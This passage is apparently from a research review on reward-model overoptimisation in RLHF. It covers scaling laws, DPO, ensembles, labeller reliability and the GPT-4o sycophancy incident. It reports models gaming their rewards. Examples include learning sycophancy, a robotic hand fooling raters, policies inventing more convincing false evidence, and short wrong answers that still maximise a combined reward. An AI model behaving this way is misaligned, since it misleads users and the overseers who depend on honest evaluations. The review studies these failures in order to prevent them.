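To show that a policy can get close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues take about $\sqrt{2M}$ texts and compare every pair, which uses no more than $M$ comparisons and reveals the full ranking. The policy then chooses the highest-ranked text that suits the prompt. The logarithm of $\sqrt{M}$ is half that of $M$, so for large datasets and budgets the gain is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{2}$. If the labels are noisy, ranking the texts by their share of wins works almost as well, given enough comparisons.

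The proof explains why the gain stops growing, but not why it falls. Its ideal reward model gives an average score to any text the comparisons contain no information about, so further optimisation against it never does harm. Real reward models can give very high scores to unfamiliar texts, and a policy exploits those scores.

The budget rule also can't be applied directly to PPO. For Stiennon's 64,832 comparisons, the logarithm in the upper limit is at most about 12, yet the final policies reached KL divergences of 14 and 18 nats and labellers still preferred their summaries. One likely reason is that some of the KL divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes that don't affect the reward.

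### Testing the data law

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They took 1,000 user prompts from the Arena website, had a language model write 600 answers to each, and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt.

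They then fitted the curve $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ to these peaks, where $a$ and $b$ are new constants. For the smallest proxy, it accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line in $M$ and 80% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$. This is strong evidence for slow, logarithmic growth, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. A curve in $\log M$ accounted for 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than the proposed law for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. For the two larger proxies, the curve with the square root fitted better when the labels had no noise.

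The growth is slow in either case. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.53 to 3.55, a factor of 1.4. The measured gain may rise by a different factor because the fitted curve includes the intercept $a$. If $a$ were −2 and $b$ were 1, for example, the gain would almost triple, from 0.53 to 1.55. Whatever the intercept, a second improvement as large as the one from 600 to 300,000 would require about 1.2 billion comparisons under the fitted law, which would cost about $1.6 billion at the low labour price of $1.30 each.

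In the noisy version of the experiment, where about a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones, the same curve still accounted for about 95% of the variation. It also fitted when the researchers replaced best-of-n with an approximation of the ideal policy for a given KL penalty, which they built by reweighting the 8,192 answers. The gold rewards were skewed towards low scores, although the proof assumes they are normally distributed. Of the four prompts the researchers examined, the creative-writing prompt had the strongest skew.

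The researchers increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, so the experiment doesn't separate the value of more comparisons from the value of more varied prompts. They also did not train any policies. Reweighting 8,192 answers cannot produce a divergence above about 9 nats, which is less than Stiennon's policies reached, so the law remains untested at the divergences usual in reinforcement learning.

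### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Policies trained with DPO overoptimise too, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes on the Reddit summaries with DPO and two related methods, using seven penalty weights for each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the human-written ones. As the policies moved farther from the starting model, their win rates rose and then fell.

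With a weak penalty, the policies often peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data and then got worse. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, moved the farthest from its starting point and overoptimised almost at once. A method called IPO was more resistant, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and the rejected text widens, so there is always some pressure to widen it. IPO instead aims for a fixed gap and penalises overshooting.

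Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the same shape as the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. The results therefore support a curve that rises and then falls, but don't show which of the two formulas is right.

This happens because the comparisons don't determine how probable texts outside the dataset should be. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two texts in each pair in the dataset. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the starting model is equally likely to write the first two. Two labellers compare those two and disagree about which is better, and nobody judges the third. The loss is lowest whenever the first two answers are equally probable. A policy that writes each of them half the time achieves this, but so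 does one that almost always writes the third and is equally likely to write either of the others. Rafailov and colleagues saw this in a small artificial task, where the texts in the dataset became less probable during training and some unseen texts became much more probable.

A developer could easily miss the decline. For DPO, neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking pairs of texts had much relation to its win rate. To find the best stopping point, the developer has to separately evaluate texts that the policy generates.

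### What a synthetic gold reward cannot show about people

A gold reward model also imitates human judgement imperfectly, and it may share faults with the proxy. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models are substantially correlated with one another. If both models score long answers too highly, an answer that is too long raises both scores, and the experiment records an improvement where a person would see none. The gold scores in these synthetic experiments could therefore start to fall later in optimisation than people's preferences would.

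One example is the sponge riddle, for which the best of 30,000 answers described a pothole as "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity". Its gold score was 0.55, higher than the 0.48 for "A sponge". By the experiment's standard, the extra optimisation had found a better answer, but most people who asked the riddle would presumably disagree.

The labels in these experiments are also simpler than human labels. Gao's labels always favour the text with the higher gold score. Aouad's noisy version adds random disagreement, but people also make systematic mistakes, such as choosing an answer that only appears to be right. In an early OpenAI experiment with human feedback, a robotic hand learned to fool people by only appearing to grasp a ball. A gold reward model trained on such judgements would give the fake grasp a high score.

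Direct human measurements of the curve are much scarcer. Stiennon's measurement covers one reward model on one kind of summary. It confirms that people's preference for the policy's outputs rises and then falls, but finding the KL divergence at which a new policy will peak still requires asking people to judge its texts at several stages of training.

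## Which flaws in the reward model do policies exploit, and what prevents it?

Stiennon's 6.7-billion-parameter reward model recognised improved summaries almost as well as people did, except when the edit made the summary shorter. In those cases, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

Reinforcement learning can strongly amplify an even smaller bias. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write a long or a short summary, and both are equally good, but the reward model scores the long one slightly higher. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of writing the long summary by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, where $\delta$ is the score gap and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. The table uses Stiennon's $\beta$ of 0.05.

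| Score gap in favour of the long summary | Preference the reward model predicts | How often the ideal policy writes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50.5% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 51.2% | 73% |
| 0.10 | 52.5% | 88% |
| 0.20 | 55.0% | 98% |

At a gap of 0.1, people would hardly care which summary they got, yet the policy writes the long one 88% of the time. Real policies tend to shift less than the formula implies, but the effect can still be large. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a feature's growth levelled off at about half of the implied amount.

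The same study tested the rule that a feature should at first change in proportion to its covariance with the reward among texts written for the same prompt. If longer answers to a prompt tend to score higher, answers will get longer, whether or not the reward model responds to length itself.

The researchers altered eight copies of a reward model to reward headings, list markers, closing summaries or lists of resources more or less than the original did. They then continued training six policies against each copy and against an unaltered control, for 54 runs in all. For six of the altered copies, the covariance correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes on which the forecasts for the six policies agreed. It also explained 82% of the size of the changes in headings, list markers and length. A forecast based only on how much each copy rewarded each feature explained only 50%, mainly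 because it missed changes in length. With the other two copies, answers grew until many hit the length limit: 48% with the copy that rewarded closing summaries more, and 30% with the copy that rewarded headings less.

### Agreement and confidence

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested whether reward models encourage it. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

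The researchers then used best-of-n to choose among ordinary answers from a supervised model. A larger $n$ made the chosen answers more sycophantic on questions where the reward model had scored agreement above correction, and less sycophantic where it had scored correction higher. A related policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the supervised model.

Average scores reliably predict whether a policy will learn to agree with users' mistakes only when optimisation is light. With stronger optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can outweigh a lower average, because the ideal policy weights each answer by an exponential of its reward. If the starting model is almost certain of the right answer whatever the user suggests, optimisation has little agreement to amplify.

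Shapira and colleagues trace the reward model's tilt toward agreement to labellers' comparisons. The tilt depends on the average log-odds of labellers' choices, so counting how often they chose the agreeing answer can mislead. Suppose they choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is dangerous. They choose agreement more than half the time overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative (about −0.09), so a perfectly fitted reward model would score correction higher on average.

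Lamparth and colleagues report that reward models also respond to how confident an answer sounds. A policy does not always pick up this bias. In their ordinary reinforcement learning runs, the policy's stated confidence did not change, and it rose only after they penalised length.

### The KL penalty

The KL penalty works well against texts the starting model would almost never write, such as a repeated title, but poorly against habits the starting model already has. In the example above, raising the share of long summaries from 50% to 88% creates a KL divergence of only 0.33 nats, which lowers the policy's reward by 0.016 points. A larger $\beta$ would restrain the habit more, but it would also hold back real improvements, because the penalty applies to good and bad changes alike.

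Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty with their synthetic gold reward. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty reached higher proxy rewards but no better gold rewards. The penalty only made training settle closer to the starting model, which has the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their hyperparameters, so the penalty may do more in other set-ups.

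### Ensembles of reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, a text that exploits one should score badly with the others. Developers can therefore train an ensemble of reward models and give the policy their average or lowest score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a gold reward model in place of labellers. Ensembles almost always did better than a single reward model, although PPO still needed a small KL penalty to remove overoptimisation completely.

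Three full reward models need about three times the memory and computation of one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes an ensemble that needs less of both, a single network with three scalar heads. In a test with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this network reduced the overoptimisation that appeared with ordinary PPO.

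How much an ensemble helps depends on how different its members' mistakes are. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for the variance of the average error $\bar{e}$ of $J$ reward models:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e}) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each model's error and $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors. With five models and independent errors, the variance falls to $0.2\sigma^2$. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to $0.6\sigma^2$, and even a hundred models reduce it only to $0.505\sigma^2$, about the same as two independent models would.

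Averaging an ensemble of reward models cannot remove errors that all its members share, and members trained on the same comparisons are likely to share any bias in them. An ensemble is therefore a poor defence against a preference for length or agreement. Shapira and colleagues found similar rates of bias towards agreement across reward models with different architectures, which fits this explanation. Afrin and Shihab cite an earlier finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles helped more when their members already differed before reward-model training, but that some failures common to every member remained.

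Disagreement among the members of an ensemble does not reveal errors they all share. If five reward models all give a padded summary a score of 2, its true quality may be 2, or it may be 1 and all five overrate it by a point. To tell which, the developer needs an outside standard, such as human judgement. A single stronger language model is an imperfect substitute, because random errors in its verdicts look the same as an error shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab show that two standards with unrelated errors can separate these two kinds of error.

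### Pessimistic and robust objectives

Using the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models is pessimistic because it assumes that the least favourable model is right. Robust optimisation extends this pessimism to reward functions outside the trained ensemble. The developer decides how far the learned scores might be wrong and looks for the policy that does best under the worst error within that limit.

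Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is too cautious. They instead minimise regret, the difference between the policy's reward and that of the best policy under the same error.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with learned scores of 2 and 1, and the scores may be wrong by up to 2 points in total. Training without a penalty would produce a policy that always chooses the first answer. Maximising the worst-case reward means choosing each answer half the time, because whichever answer the policy favours could be the overrated one. Minimising the worst-case regret also hedges, but it keeps the reward model's ranking by choosing the first answer 75% of the time. Its worst-case regret is 0.75, compared with 1 for always choosing the first answer and 1.5 for the even split.

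Wang, Liu and Blanchet compared the highest reward each method reached, as measured by a gold reward model. GRPO with their regret objective reached 1.43, ahead of ordinary GRPO at 1.27 and PPO at 1.20. Maximising the worst-case reward reached only 0.79, so that kind of pessimism gave worse results than ordinary GRPO or PPO. These are peak values, and a developer would have to stop training at the right moment to obtain them. The developer must also choose how large an error in the reward model to allow for. If the allowance is too small, training relies almost completely on the reward model, and if it is very large, the policy chooses among answers nearly at random.

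### Fresh comparisons

Collecting further rounds of comparisons, as Stiennon and colleagues did, can correct the reward model itself, because labellers can reject the texts it scores too highly.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this procedure with a 410-million-parameter policy, much smaller reward models, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of labellers. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed to below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. When each round's policy started again from the supervised model, the fourth-round policies stayed above zero even at those distances. The gains shrank after the third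 round, and some overoptimisation remained.

Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked best. By the fourth round, that version had four times as much data as in the first, which accounts for only part of the improvement. Reward models trained on just the latest 1,000 instructions also did much better than the first-round model, so it also helped that the comparisons came from a recent policy. Averaging the scores of reward models from different rounds was not significantly better than using the newest one alone.

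Restarting each round from the supervised model worked most reliably. When the researchers continued from the previous round's policy instead, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Developers who find that a policy has overoptimised should probably go back to an earlier version rather than try to repair it.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe how repeatedly retraining the reward model can reinforce its errors. If the reward model learns only from the current policy's texts, the policy determines what the reward model learns next, and ordinary reinforcement learning ignores this influence. The policy moves towards texts that the reward model overrates, and these texts then dominate the next training set. In their small-scale tests, retraining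 was especially likely to reinforce errors when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences.

Gauthier and colleagues add a term to the policy's objective that estimates how training on each text would change the reward model's future scores. This should steer the policy away from texts that the reward model currently overrates. They report that it prevented the collapse in simulations and in training with a 1-billion-parameter language model. Keeping the older comparisons, as Wolf and colleagues did, should also weaken the feedback loop, because the newest policy then supplies only part of the data. Neither measure can correct the labellers' own preference for long or agreeable text.

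### Removing one bias can strengthen another

A developer who knows which feature a policy exploits can subtract it from the reward. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that keeps a policy from agreeing with false beliefs more often than the starting model does:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

The developer subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward of every agreeing answer. The size of $\lambda$ depends on two averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the starting model: $m_1$ over agreeing answers and $m_0$ over correcting ones. If every agreeing answer scores 0.1 higher than every correcting one, $\lambda$ is 0.1. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with this correction. The correction also requires a program that detects agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

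Lamparth and colleagues show that a correction can achieve its aim and still make the policy worse. In their GRPO experiment, they subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token the policy wrote. The strongest penalty lowered the reward by 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran the training four times at each of three settings, one of which had no penalty.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
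|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third measure is the probability that the policy states higher confidence in a correct answer than in an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and gave far fewer correct answers. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the damage. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the damage.

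Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They argue that when length was penalized, the policy raised its reward by sounding more confident instead, since hedging takes words. The experiment shows that the penalty caused harm, but it does not prove that the shift to confidence explains all of it. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, and shorter answers may also have left the policy less room to work out the answer.

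Length may also be linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although sycophancy did not change significantly in their own training runs.

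Adding several rewards can cause a similar failure even when each reward measures something useful. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on maths problems with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. In one run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between steps 35 and 40, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. The decline was easy to find because a program could mark the answers. With summaries or stories, people would have to read the texts to find it.

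### Why a fixed dataset cannot show whether a correction worked

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of texts. They may check that its scores no longer correlate with length and that it still ranks the texts accurately. But the policy will write different texts, which depend partly on its tendencies at the start of training.

Suppose a reward model gives 0.1 points for each unit of length, and a developer removes exactly that amount. One starting model's long answers are no more or less confident than its short ones. Another's long answers contain more hedging, so that length and confidence have a covariance of −0.5. If the features are normally distributed and the reward is linear in them, removing the length reward changes the ideal policy's average confidence by

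$$-\frac{0.1 \times \text{covariance}}{\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.05, the first policy's confidence does not change and the second's rises by 1 unit. Both cases have the same corrected reward model, with the same scores on the fixed dataset.

Lamparth and colleagues prove this more generally. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting model. Every test on the fixed dataset gives the same results in all four, even if the developer knows the true quality of each text. After training, the correction has worked in the first case. In the second, it has improved quality but shifted another bias. In the third, it has replaced one bias with another without improving quality, and in the fourth, it has removed too much and lowered quality.

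They also retested a published correction for length bias on five reward models. Across all the prompts in one dataset, it cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n chooses among answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the correlation after the correction was negative for all four state-of-the-art models. For three of them, it was farther from zero than before. On maths questions, one model chose correct answers 3.6 percentage points less often after the correction.

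Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to show that a correction had removed one bias without strengthening another. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the fall appeared only in the retests. Another 12 measured an improvement in quality on texts from the optimised policy, but did not report how other features changed, which is needed to rule out one bias replacing another. The remaining 13 did not measure quality on such texts. None of the 30 measured the optimised policy's confidence, the feature that rose in the length-penalty experiment.

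Detecting substitution requires optimising a policy. The developer optimises the same starting model twice, once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, using best-of-n or a short reinforcement learning run. The developer then compares the resulting texts for quality and for every suspected feature, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements distinguish the four outcomes, and they recommend repeating the test with a second, unrelated starting model. They also advise reporting the overall scale of the rewards, because a correction that shrinks or stretches the scores changes the effective strength of the KL penalty. The test cannot detect substitution towards features that nobody measured.

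A short test run can also favour the wrong correction. In the forecasting study by Wang and colleagues, the covariance ranked the altered reward models by how much they widened or narrowed the gap between proxy and gold reward over the first 30 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the ranking had reversed, although it held for three real upgrades to the reward model. Developers should therefore repeat the measurements after as much training as they plan to use.

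## How far can human raters be trusted?

In most of the studies described so far, people both supplied the comparisons that trained the reward model and judged whether the resulting policy was better. Random mistakes do limited harm in either role, because they favour each system about equally often and largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons. But when most labellers share a mistake, the reward model learns it, the policy exploits it, and the final evaluators count the result as an improvement.

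### When labellers rewarded copying

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained "smart copiers" from GPT-2, policies that copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred the policies' summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news, but Ziegler's team thought the summaries were fairly poor, according to Stiennon and colleagues.

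Labellers had one good reason to like copying: they were instructed to mark a summary down for information that was not in the text, and the instructions did not mention copying. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each type of policy. For the copying policy, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate. Policies that started from a supervised model copied far less, but only 11 of their Reddit summaries and 20 of their news summaries were accurate, because they often swapped names or combined sentences wrongly.

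Accuracy does not explain why labellers also preferred copies to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers took a shortcut by checking for copied sentences, and this might explain the preference, because checking for copying is much quicker than judging whether a summary covers the right points. For news, the labellers may still have been partly right, since Stiennon's labellers later also rated the opening sentences of an article above its reference summary. For Reddit posts, Ziegler's labellers preferred the first three sentences to the poster's own summary 97% of the time, while Stiennon and colleagues found that simple copying did poorly with their labellers. The two studies filtered the posts differently and allowed different lengths, but a preference as strong as 97% suggests that the labellers also applied different standards.

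Scale AI, the company that supplied Ziegler's labellers, checked their work by mixing in test questions on which several trusted labellers had agreed, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. This catches careless work but misses any shortcut that the trusted labellers also take. The researchers also collected comparisons continuously while the policy trained, so a poor labeller's answers could enter the reward model's training data before anyone noticed.

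### Training and monitoring the labellers

Stiennon and colleagues instead collected comparisons in large batches, which left time for checks. They first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements, then wrote the instructions. During paid training, new labellers learned which summary the researchers had chosen in some pairs, and why. The researchers kept the labellers who worked fast enough and agreed with their choices often enough.

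After that, 10% to 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare labellers and show them where they differed. Labellers could ask questions in a chat room or on video calls. The researchers paid by the hour, so labellers did not earn more by rushing.

The researchers also checked whether the labellers' standards drifted over time. Most batches included comparisons between a supervised model's summaries and the human-written ones. A change in how often labellers preferred one to the other would have suggested drift, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

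On pairs of summaries from the smaller supervised model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The standard errors are two and four points, so the rates are about equal. The 2019 rates were much lower, partly because those labellers chose the best of four summaries, where guessing produces 25% agreement instead of the 50% expected for pairs. The table therefore also gives agreement above chance as a share of the maximum possible above chance.

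| Who agreed | 2019, best of four | 2019, above chance | 2020, better of two | 2020, above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% | 48% | 73% | 46% |
| Two labellers | 46% | 28% | 72% | 44% |
| A labeller and a researcher | 38% | 17% | 77% | 54% |

The two studies used different summaries, and the 2020 figures come from different samples, so the corrected rates are only a rough guide. (The 2019 study's main text gives 46% for agreement between labellers and researchers, apparently by mistake, since its table gives 38%.) Still, researchers agreed with one another about equally well in both years, while labellers' corrected rate of agreement with them roughly tripled. This is strong evidence that the training and monitoring worked.

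High agreement shows that labellers apply the researchers' standard, but that standard could be wrong. Stiennon and colleagues kept the labellers who agreed with them, so any mistaken preference the researchers shared would have passed into the data. They accept this for summaries, where they defined the task as writing the summaries they judged best. For tasks where people disagree more about what is good, they say that researchers' labels are probably the wrong standard and that developers should hire people from the groups the technology affects.

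### What 73% agreement implies

Disagreement limits how well a reward model can predict one person's choice, but the limit is not necessarily 73%. Suppose that on every pair, each judge independently picks the better summary with probability $q$. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

If $a$ is 0.73, $q$ is about 0.84, so a reward model that always identified the better summary would match a single judge 84% of the time. If instead everyone agreed on 46% of the pairs and the rest were toss-ups, two judges would still agree 73% of the time, but no reward model could match a single judge more often than that. With a real mixture of easy and hard pairs, the ceiling lies between 73% and 84%.

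The same disagreement pulls win rates towards 50%. If labellers pick the better summary 84% of the time, a policy that writes the better summary for every post wins 84% of its comparisons, and a policy that writes the better summary for 65% of posts wins about 60%.

When Stiennon and colleagues used the most common choice of three labellers instead of a single labeller's choice, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. The formula above predicts a rise to 78%. If the disagreements had all been toss-ups, voting would not have raised agreement, so most of the disagreement was the kind that voting can reduce.

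A vote can't show whether the minority made a mistake or has different taste. If 70% of labellers choose the more detailed of two summaries, the other 30% may have missed something, or they may consistently prefer short summaries. More votes would correct the mistakes, but if labellers differ in taste, they would only establish more precisely what the majority likes.

Asking the same people about the same pair again would help to separate taste from carelessness, because taste should be more stable. Discussion helps too. When Stiennon's researchers discussed pairs with one another, they agreed about 95% of the time, so many of their earlier disagreements probably came from oversights or different readings of the task. But people also give way to colleagues in a discussion, so the figure may overstate their real agreement.

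*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a study of preference data in which labellers disagreed for systematic reasons on more than 30% of the examples.

The usual accuracy test is insensitive to noisy labels. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in randomly chosen comparisons from the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless data and trained two small reward models on the altered data. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving when 16% of the labels were wrong for one model and 33% for the other.

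Bradley and Terry's formula explains the difference. If 73% of labellers prefer one summary to another, the best-fitting gap between the summaries' rewards is 1. Swapping 10% of the labels lowers the share to 68% and the gap to 0.77, while swapping 30% lowers them to 59% and 0.37. The preferred summary still scores higher in both cases, so accuracy need not change, but reinforcement learning receives a weaker signal.

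Errors on close pairs did the most damage. The signal almost disappeared when Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, but it stayed largely intact when Wu swapped the 30% with the largest gaps. Labellers are most likely to make mistakes on close pairs, so an experiment with random swaps probably understates the harm from real errors.

### Can optimisation make wrong answers more convincing?

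Ziegler and colleagues could see that their policies were copying. Mistakes are more dangerous when raters are unlikely to notice them in the time they have. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether optimisation produces such mistakes, using two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with passages of about 5,000 tokens, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In APPS, it wrote programs to solve coding problems.

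For QuALITY, the researchers trained policies with PPO against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers and the arguments for them, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers to their own prompts. For APPS, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people mostly judged programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This rule correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as the verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

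The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer, and 10 students with Python experience, who had 10 minutes for each program. The researchers paid both groups more for correct judgements. The labellers did not know which model had written an answer, and nobody judged the same question twice.

| Measure | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, Chatbot Arena reward | APPS, two simple tests |
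|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in answers that labellers accepted | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that labellers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Labellers accepted more answers after training, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. The bottom row shows the false positive rate, measured only on questions that both the original and the optimised model got wrong. It rose by 24.1 percentage points with the task-specific reward, 23.5 with the Chatbot Arena reward and 18.3 on APPS. After training with the task-specific reward, labellers were wrong more than half the time.

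Lack of effort does not explain the result. Labellers used the full three minutes for both QuALITY models and spent slightly longer on the optimised model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540). In each of the three settings, at least 71% of the labellers made more errors with the optimised model. Both QuALITY models invented evidence, but the optimised model's inventions were more convincing and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. In one programming example, the optimised model's program passed every test that the labellers wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

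The researchers could measure all this because they had answer keys. Groups of people without a time limit had determined the correct answers for QuALITY, and APPS has about 34 tests per problem. Without the keys, the researchers would have seen only that the labellers' acceptance rate rose by 6 to 14 points, which would have looked like progress.

A patient reader can check a summary's statements against the source, although there is no answer key for its overall quality. Developers can have a sample of summaries checked slowly and count how often labellers working at normal speed accepted a false statement. A story has no such source, so the best available check is a slower reading by people who had no part in the training.

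### A dispute over the evidence

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code withheld the information needed to answer correctly. It cut the QuALITY stories to about 480 tokens for the policy, and GPT-4o rated about 86% to 88% of the shortened examples as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the answers and the argument, but none of the story. The policy usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognise it, so training mainly rewarded persuasive argument. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policies gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

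Chandna and colleagues then reran the Chatbot Arena version with the full story, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Truncation therefore can't fully explain the original result. They reran only this setting and did not repeat the human study. They also found that the program had cut off about a third of the prompts in APPS.

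Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say truncation is common in popular training software and that they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

After this exchange, the experiment is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. It still supports the narrower claim that, when nothing in training checks answers against the source, optimisation can make wrong answers more convincing, even to people who have the source but little time to read it. Labellers who skim an article before comparing two summaries create much the same conditions. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk, and they point out that it has already appeared in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

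*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that ratings and misleading text increased together. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of answers the top rating, which the study describes as a 48% increase. In one of its benchmarks, the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead).

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

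On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o the next day.

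The update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so their feedback had probably increased the sycophancy. In its first post about the incident, the company had already said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

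Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and no launch test measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

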